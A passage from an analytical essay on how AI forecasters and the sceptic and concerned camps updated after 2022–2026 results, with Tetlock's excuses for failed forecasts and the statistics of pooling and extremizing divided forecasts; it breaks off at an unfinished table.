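The numbers support that conclusion less well than they seem to, because each group was asked how it would respond if people in the other camp moved towards its own view. If alignment researchers became less worried, a sceptic at 0.1 percent would have almost no room to follow them. If superforecasters became more worried, they would be moving towards a view the concerned group already held. Nobody asked the sceptics what they would do if the alignment researchers doubled their estimates, or the concerned group what they would do if superforecasters halved theirs.

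Participants' comments are better evidence of distrust. One sceptic remarked that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if their reasons were unconvincing now, a later change of mind need not count for much unless they gave good new reasons. This sceptic would still consider evidence without deferring to the researchers' judgement.

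## How the camps responded when forecasts came due

Several forecasts about AI's abilities from the 2022 tournament have come due, though there is still no conclusive evidence about extinction. Most of the outcomes were closer to what the participants who expected faster progress had forecast. A closed camp would explain its misses away instead of changing its forecasts.

### Seven ways to explain a miss

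In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts, and *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports what he learned from nearly 300 people over about two decades. He asked some of them beforehand how much each outcome would change their confidence in their general theories. People whose forecasts came true usually became more confident, much as they had said they would. People whose forecasts failed lowered their confidence far less than they had promised, and offered explanations that Tetlock sorted into seven kinds. The examples here apply them to AI:

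| Defence | What it might sound like after a missed AI forecast |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | I said this would happen if spending kept rising, and it didn't. |
| An outside shock intervened | A war cut off the supply of chips. |
| Almost right | The model fell two points short. |
| Just early | It will still happen, only later. |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast technology. |
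| The right mistake | Warning too soon is better than warning too late. |
| Unlikely things happen | I said 10 percent, and some 10 percent events occur. |

Any of these may be true, but Tetlock complained that experts used them selectively, since people who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

Saying that a failed forecast was "just early" is especially tempting in debates about AI, because most people expect the technology to keep improving. Even when this is true, the missed date is evidence against the theory behind the forecast. Suppose one theory gives an event a 90 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and a rival theory gives it 30 percent. If the event doesn't happen by then, that outcome had a 10 percent chance under the first theory and a 70 percent chance under the rival. Someone who was 80 percent sure of the first theory, and gave the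 rival the other 20 percent, should now be only about 36 percent sure of the first, even though the event may still happen later.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

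| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A superforecaster could reply that unlikely things happen, which is a more reasonable answer to one surprise than to four. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four. That is enough to require a noticeable update about the speed of AI progress, but not to discredit the superforecasters.

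Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Expecting fast change across technologies therefore made the experts' forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on these.

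Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants did better than the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

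### Why equal accuracy settled so little

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people with more accurate short-run forecasts were more or less worried about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero.

Each camp can use this result to make a valid point. A sceptic can say that the people who feared AI most earned no special authority from their forecasts, even though they expected faster progress. A concerned person can say that superforecasters, whose record was the main reason to defer to them, did no better than specialists. If accurate forecasters are spread evenly across views of the long run, knowing who was accurate is almost no evidence about which view is correct (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

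The questions were also poorly suited to settling the dispute, because a score on the MATH benchmark is evidence about what AI can do, while the two groups in 2022 disagreed mostly about what a very capable AI would do to people. Karger and colleagues had proposed such tournaments partly because long-term debates stall when nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims. Short-run accuracy was a natural way to weigh them, but so far it hasn't worked.

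Anyone in either camp who cites the lack of correlation should be able to say what they would have conceded if the most accurate quarter of forecasters had disagreed with them. "Nothing, because three-year forecasts aren't evidence about 2100" is a defensible answer, but people who give it can't also cite a superforecaster's record in support of a low estimate. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

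### A panel that answered twice

The tournament's scores show who was wrong, but not whether they changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in June 2025, is better suited to showing whether people update, because the same people answer some of the same questions again. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, plus superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, is a co-author.

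One question used a ten-point scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, for how much a technology changes society. Credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel forecast where AI would stand in 2040, first in summer 2025 and again about nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average for people who answered both times:

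| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups halved, which is the opposite of belief polarization. Between 2025 and 2026, the most common view among superforecasters changed from AI being a technology of the decade, like credit cards, to AI being a technology of the century, like electricity.

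Among experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. A person in this group could still have changed their mind a good deal, because one point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Another 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point. Nine months of news gave people little reason to expect much less of AI, so some of that movement was probably noise.

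It is harder to judge whether the panel updated enough, because its members kept being surprised in the same direction. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the post offered an "almost right" defence. The section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still wrong, but a gain of two problems is less dramatic than reaching the 2030 figure five years early.

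The next surprise came faster. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected this length to reach about three and a half hours at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Under the averaging rule, people who expect to be surprised upwards again should raise their forecasts now. Superforecasters may have begun to do this. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

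### Risk forecasts since 2022

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, and the superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. In May and June 2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size at 2 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

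Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts were less worried than the tournament's experts had been without that assumption. This doesn't show that any expert became less worried, because the two groups were made up of different kinds of people. The tournament's AI specialists included people who worked on AI's dangers, while LEAP recruited widely cited scientists, economists and company staff, few of whom worked on catastrophic risk. The comparison suggests that the 2022 gap was partly between superforecasters and one kind of expert, rather than experts in general.

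People who doubt that AI will cause extinction don't necessarily think it is safe, and little disagreement remains between superforecasters and experts about smaller disasters. In LEAP, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent.

LEAP's conditional forecasts also let observers check whether experts later update consistently. In 2025 the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, although the Forecasting Research Institute revised its description of that question in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to it. Suppose an expert who gives that figure and holds the median views on catastrophe later raises the chance of rapid progress to 40 percent, taking the extra 17 points from the slow scenario. Their forecast of catastrophe should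 rise by 17 percent of the eight-point difference between the two scenarios, or about 1.4 points. If they left that forecast unchanged, they would have to explain why.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's clearest test so far is a question from August and September 2025 about whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of experts said 10 percent or less and another quarter said at least 50 percent.

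In September 2026, about a year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by an internal AI system, with a proof in Lean. It showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The company had set its model on all six open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Even then, superforecasters on the panel gave only a 10 percent chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six, followed in November.

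The 2025 question, however, may not resolve as "yes" soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained that the Clay institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years and win general acceptance. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. He therefore put the chance of a "yes" at 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

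On that reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" although AI solved a problem in 2026, and Mayland will earn a nearly perfect Brier score on it. LEAP's criteria are looser than his reading, since they ask for credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution, and don't mention a prize. The scores for 2030 depend heavily on the ruling:

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
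|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower-quartile expert) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (upper-quartile expert) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The criteria allow the "conditions were not met" defence in two more ways. A panel of mathematicians must agree that the AI's part of the solution probably could not have been produced without AI. Hours after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the draft holds up, the panel might rule that Alpöge's proof fails this condition. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof solves the Clay problem as written, but relies on an element that many experts had not imagined as part of the problem, so some may call it a loophole. In November Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger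 result on the same equations, so that objection may not last.

The ruling will determine forecasters' scores, but how they should update depends more on their reasons. Some who gave low probabilities had pointed to the two-year rule, and nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts them. Others had written that AI of the current kind could not do creative mathematics, or that the field needed entirely new architectures. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. People who reasoned this way were wrong about AI, even if the question resolves "no" on a technicality.

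High forecasters who want credit for trusting industry leaders should also count the leaders' misses. Many had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem, but a different company solved it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That October he maintained that this was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. His original claim had no such limit, so he was adding a "conditions" defence after the deadline. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to show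 how reliable company leaders are in general.

### Concerned forecasters and the slow months of 2025

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company builds an AI better than any human programmer by March 2027 and a superintelligence around the end of that year. Progress then seemed to slow. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August, and commentators talked of a bubble.

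In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. He added that the authors' estimates had already been later than 2027 when they published. This was true, but it is an awkward defence because most readers would remember the year in the title. At the end of December their group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. In spring 2026, after stronger systems had appeared, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their estimates about a year and a half earlier.

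These forecasters moved their dates later when progress looked slow and earlier when it looked fast, and they published the numbers both times. A group that treated all news as confirmation would not do this. A critic can fairly say that they revised only their dates for powerful AI, and that a long delay should also lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because it gives people more time to prepare.

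Others in the camp argued that the date mattered little. In a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article on the camp's undeterred mood, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that nobody who heard of an asteroid due to strike in 2067 would wait until 2066 to think about it. This is a good argument for preparing early, and people who never gave an early date can use it freely. For people who did predict AI by 2027, though, it resembles Tetlock's "right mistake", because it defends the warning without explaining the forecast.

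Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. His response has a different weakness, because it relies on people having named the problem in advance as a warning sign. Kai Williams traces the problem's symbolic role to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. That story illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, but it doesn't predict that a proof would come shortly before a disaster, and it gives no probability that anyone could score.

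The forecasts of the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration are better evidence of what the camp had expected. Their median forecast of catastrophe was, if anything, slightly lower if AI solved a problem of this kind, and they gave no sign of seeing such a proof as an alarm. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods will speed up AI research, which may be a better argument than theirs. But he can make that argument after the event, and a sceptic who didn't accept the warning sign beforehand doesn't have to update on it.

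### Sceptics after the results of 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction was bold because AI forecasters have improved quickly.

AI forecasters have quickly narrowed the gap with professionals on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. The AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters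 on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from its own test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands, because AI has matched humans but not beaten them. But the evidence has moved towards the outcome they ruled out, and someone who held their view in 2025 should hold it less firmly now. The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because it has no date and allows the human teams to use simple automated tools. If those tools come to include AI, a human team could stay level with AI indefinitely by copying it.

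Their larger thesis is that AI will spread through the economy slowly, even if its abilities grow fast. They can therefore reasonably treat a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as weak evidence against it, but adoption rates are a more direct test. LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. A much higher actual share would count against the thesis.

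In October 2025, Silver said that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. If the institute's finding of parity holds up, AI matched them within nine months, about a decade sooner than Silver predicted. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has been slower to accept such conclusions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary of an earlier survey on this question left out nuances in the full report. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make its reading wrong.

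Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, was more open about his own miss. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) quoted that sentence, said it had probably been true at the time, and explained what had changed. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but they had since solved open problems in mathematics. He also disclosed that he had been working with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a reason to favor the new view. Still, he identified the doubt that the evidence had removed, which few people on either side do.

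Marcus made no such retraction after the Riemann proof, and his 2024 prediction about mathematics didn't require one. His explanation, that the result needed a gifted human guide and Lean, fits the Navier–Stokes proof a little less well because, by OpenAI's account, its AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours afterwards.

Marcus has also bet money on his broader doubts. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-quality books, producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who thinks AI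 has less than a 91 percent chance of succeeding, so a win for him would be only weak evidence for scepticism. A loss would be much harder to dismiss, because he helped to write the list and it covers far more than mathematics.

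## What divided camps do to a pooled forecast

The AI forecasts people quote are usually pooled forecasts, which combine many people's probabilities into one, such as a panel's median or a betting market's price. Pooling normally makes forecasts more accurate, but it helps much less when the forecasters belong to opposed camps, because the result can then depend more on who took part than on what they know.

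### Why camps weaken the wisdom of crowds

Averaging forecasts cancels most of their error if the errors are independent, because some people guess too high where others guess too low. Members of a camp read the same essays and trust the same people, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and averaging cancels less of them.

Suppose each person's error has two parts, one shared by everyone in the camp and one of their own. With two equal camps, *n* people in total and no link between the camps' errors, the variance of the mean forecast (its average squared error) is

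$$\frac{c^2}{2} + \frac{e^2}{n}$$

where *c* is the typical size of the shared error and *e* that of the personal one. If both are 10 percentage points, a panel of 22 people has a typical error of 7.4 points, and a panel of 2,200 has one of 7.1. If everyone's whole error had been independent, the figures would have been 3.0 and 0.3. The larger panel looks far more authoritative but is hardly more accurate. The mean does better than this if the camps err in opposite directions, and worse if they err in the same one, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did when they underestimated AI's progress.

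Even in a divided group, the mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the group's members. Suppose one camp gives an AI catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance, an equally large camp gives it 20 percent, and no catastrophe happens. The sceptics score almost 0 and the concerned camp scores 0.04, for an average of 0.02. The mean forecast scores 0.01, which is better than that average but worse than the sceptics' score.

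### One divided group and three answers

Those two numbers are the final medians of the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people in the 2023 collaboration. If everyone had given their group's median, the mean would be about 10 percent.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptics' odds are about 0.0012 and the concerned group's are 0.25, so the pooled odds are

$$\sqrt{0.0012 \times 0.25} \approx 0.0173$$

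which is a probability of 1.7 percent. The median has no natural value here, since the middle of the group falls in the gap between the camps, and by convention people split the difference. One more guest settles it:

| Who takes part | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 12 sceptics, 11 concerned | 9.6% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
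| 11 sceptics, 12 concerned | 10.5% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 16 sceptics, 6 concerned | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 6 sceptics, 16 concerned | 14.6% | 5.5% | 20% |

Nobody changes their mind anywhere in this table, yet the pooled forecast runs from 0.12 to 20 percent.

The mean suits a reader who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which, and so gives each a probability of one half. The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better, because it gives the same result whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating. Suppose everyone sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The forecasts rise to 0.36 percent and 43 percent, and their mean is 21.6 percent, but updating the old mean on the same evidence gives 25.1 percent. The geometric mean gives 4.9 percent either way. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, which protects it against unreasonable forecasters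 and typing errors.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because it is sensitive to very low forecasts. If one of the 11 sceptics gave one in a hundred million instead of 0.12 percent, the pooled forecast would drop from 1.7 to 1.0 percent, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero. The arithmetic mean would barely change in either case.

The researchers chose equal numbers from each camp, so the balance doesn't show how opinion divides among people who know the subject. Most panels are put together less deliberately. On Metaculus in 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, but only 168 had forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI). The pooled answer from those 168 was 1 percent. People who answer the extinction question may differ a good deal from those who skip it.

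Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out, a pooled forecast can change simply because different people are forecasting. If four of the 11 concerned people lost interest and left, the mean would drop from 10.1 to 7.9 percent, and a journalist could report that fears of AI were easing.

### Pushing the pool away from 50 percent

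Averaging forecasts can also understate the combined evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin for which every bias is equally likely. Two experts forecast whether it will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one flip land heads and so has raised their forecast from one half to two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, two-thirds is correct. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct forecast is three-quarters, but any average of their forecasts is still two-thirds.

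Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50 percent, towards 0 or 100. A simple way is to raise the pooled odds to a power above 1. In the coin example, a power of about 1.6 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3 to 1.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in a model where forecasters hold different amounts of information, slightly extremizing their average forecast is more likely to help than to hurt, though it isn't guaranteed to help. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much their information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a close-knit team needs little extremizing, while an average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

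Extremizing a pooled forecast, which means pushing it further from 50 percent, is harder to justify when the forecasters are in divided camps. Members of one camp mostly share their evidence, so their agreement justifies only a small push. The camps also differ from each other partly because they began with different priors, which a formula can't combine as if they were evidence. Raising the pooled odds of 0.0173 to the power of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 1.7 to 0.23 percent, nearly the sceptics' own figure, even though nobody has supplied a new argument.

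Extremizing may also push the forecast in the wrong direction. The 2015 study of real-valued forecasts describes an average as too close to the forecast one would make with no special information. The correction should therefore move the average away from that forecast, which need not be 50 percent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) likewise builds the shared base rate into the pooled forecast. Suppose everyone agrees on a base rate of 1 percent, and separate evidence takes two people to 10 percent each. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together they justify about 55 percent. Extremizing the 10 percent average away from 50 percent, by raising its odds to the power of 1.5, lowers it to 3.6 percent.

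The camps don't agree on a base rate for an AI catastrophe because they start from different precedents. Until they do, nobody can say whether to adjust the pooled forecast up or down.

### The cost of not updating

Refusing to update makes forecasts worse. If the evidence supports 75 percent and a forecaster stays at 50, their expected Brier score rises by the square of the gap, which is 0.25² or 0.0625. That takes it from 0.1875 to 0.25, a third worse.

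Pooling hides some of the error from forecasters who don't update. If the evidence supports a forecast of 75 percent, and half a panel moves there while the other half stays at 50, the mean is 62.5 percent. That adds about 0.016 to the expected Brier score, a quarter of what a forecast of 50 percent would add. The panel's score looks respectable because the people who updated partly make up for those who didn't.

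The scoring penalty for ignoring evidence is very small when the event is rare. A forecaster who stays at 0.1 percent when the evidence supports 1 percent adds only 0.00008 to their expected Brier score, but a government using that forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention would be relying on a probability ten times too low. A camp can therefore ignore a great deal of evidence about catastrophe without noticeably worsening its record.

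### When the camps answer different questions

A pooled forecast is meaningful only if everyone forecast the same thing. Forecasts of AGI show how easily that fails, as these four show:

| Who is forecasting | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Someone devises, tests and publicly announces a general AI system | Median of November 2030 |
| Manifold traders | AGI arrives | Even chance by 2036 |
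| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Kalshi and Polymarket traders | OpenAI announces that it has developed AGI | 11 to 15 percent for the following year |

The two market rows come from The Information. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, let people trade on events with real money. The LEAP row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, which required the system to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

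According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, forecasters often mean different things by AGI, and the same person may use different definitions at different times. Two people could therefore agree completely about the next 25 years of AI and still give dates for AGI that are 20 years apart.

Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left this to agreement among "industry experts". One commenter wanted to bet but refused because they considered industry experts biased, and asked for a testable definition. Another trader bet on "no" because the criteria required a single system that could, among other things, learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

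Fixed tests also draw criticism. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance of yes, with very little money at stake. It resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Precise tests leave little room for a biased judge, but people then argue about whether passing them amounts to general intelligence. Relying on a judge allows for common sense but leads to arguments about whether the judge is fair.

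Distrust of the judges damages a pooled forecast even when everyone takes part. A sceptic might think AGI is 10 percent likely by some date, and that industry judges would have a 50 percent chance of declaring it even if it hadn't arrived. That person should give a 55 percent chance that the question resolves "yes" (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5). An enthusiast who trusts the judges and thinks AGI is 55 percent likely would give the same number. The pooled forecast would also be 55 percent, which hides their disagreement about both AGI and the judges.

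### The dispute over the LEAP survey

In 2025 the institute wanted its expert panel, LEAP, to forecast how fast AI would progress by 2030. It also wanted to score the forecasts, but in 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true. So it asked the panelists what percentage of them would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI's progress. Karger and colleagues had recommended a similar idea in 2022, called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's judgements.

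The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, and Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

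Another forum member, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much the difference could matter. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. This expert expects the panel to recognise it 90 percent of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

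$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$$

If the 90 and 20 percent are instead the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case, the best answer to LEAP's question is again 36 if the scoring rule squares the errors, as LEAP's did, but 20 if it uses their absolute size. So an expert with a single opinion about AI could correctly answer 23, 36 or 20, depending on the question and the scoring. Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic at the end of a question that ran to more than three pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it.

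The institute's researchers corrected the paper and their forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers, arguing that even an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can fairly predict what colleagues will say. Titotal replied that a single question cannot separate what people think about AI from what they think about the panel. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that this was fair. The corrected wording is accurate, but it is still unclear how respondents understood the question.

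Bouchard also considered even the "slow" scenario close to AGI and feared that making it the lowest option would push answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario, but this did not resolve the complaint. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect the same kind of disagreement.

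The wording of a question can affect a pooled forecast more than any camp does. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

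By spring 2026 the institute was asking a clearer question about AGI, which was how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. That is a real probability, but it still combines experts' views of AI with their guesses about how the panel will judge it. Such answers are also less accurate when people misjudge how many others agree with them, as the strongest believers in AI risk did in the 2022 tournament.

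### When the number is a badge

"P(doom)", the best-known number in the debate, is a person's probability that AI will cause a disaster, but people rarely say how large a disaster, by when, or whether they assume that powerful AI gets built. People who argue about AI in public now use it as a quick way to show which side they are on, since almost any answer above 10 percent places someone in the concerned camp and almost any answer below 1 percent places them outside it.

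If Kahan's argument about group identity applies to estimates of AI risk, people have a social reason not to change theirs, and a pooled estimate roughly measures how many members of each camp answered. This is an inference, and the 2023 collaboration counts somewhat against it. Its concerned group gave clearly different answers to precise questions about deliberate extinction, an existential catastrophe and a wider set of bad outcomes. People who were only signalling their camp would have had little reason to distinguish these. Such signalling is more likely to be a problem on social media and in interviews, where nobody defines the outcome.

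### Reporting belief and plausibility

A single number can also hide how little a person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

His example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone forced to give a probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides that have a star.

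For a catastrophe, an expert divides 100 percent among certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The 2023 study's groups began 250 times apart, but Lohn shows that their Belief could have been identical:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Belief to Plausibility |
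|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% to about 50% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 0.05% to about 99.9% |

On these figures, the camps would agree that there is almost no positive evidence of catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. Lohn doesn't claim that they actually think this. From the reasons they gave, he expects the concerned group to have a higher *C* and the sceptics a higher *N*. But the original study didn't ask for these values separately, so its single numbers can't show whether he is right.

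Combining experts is harder. Lohn takes two who put catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent, and shows how much depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85 and 80 percent:

| Treatment of the remainder | Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility |
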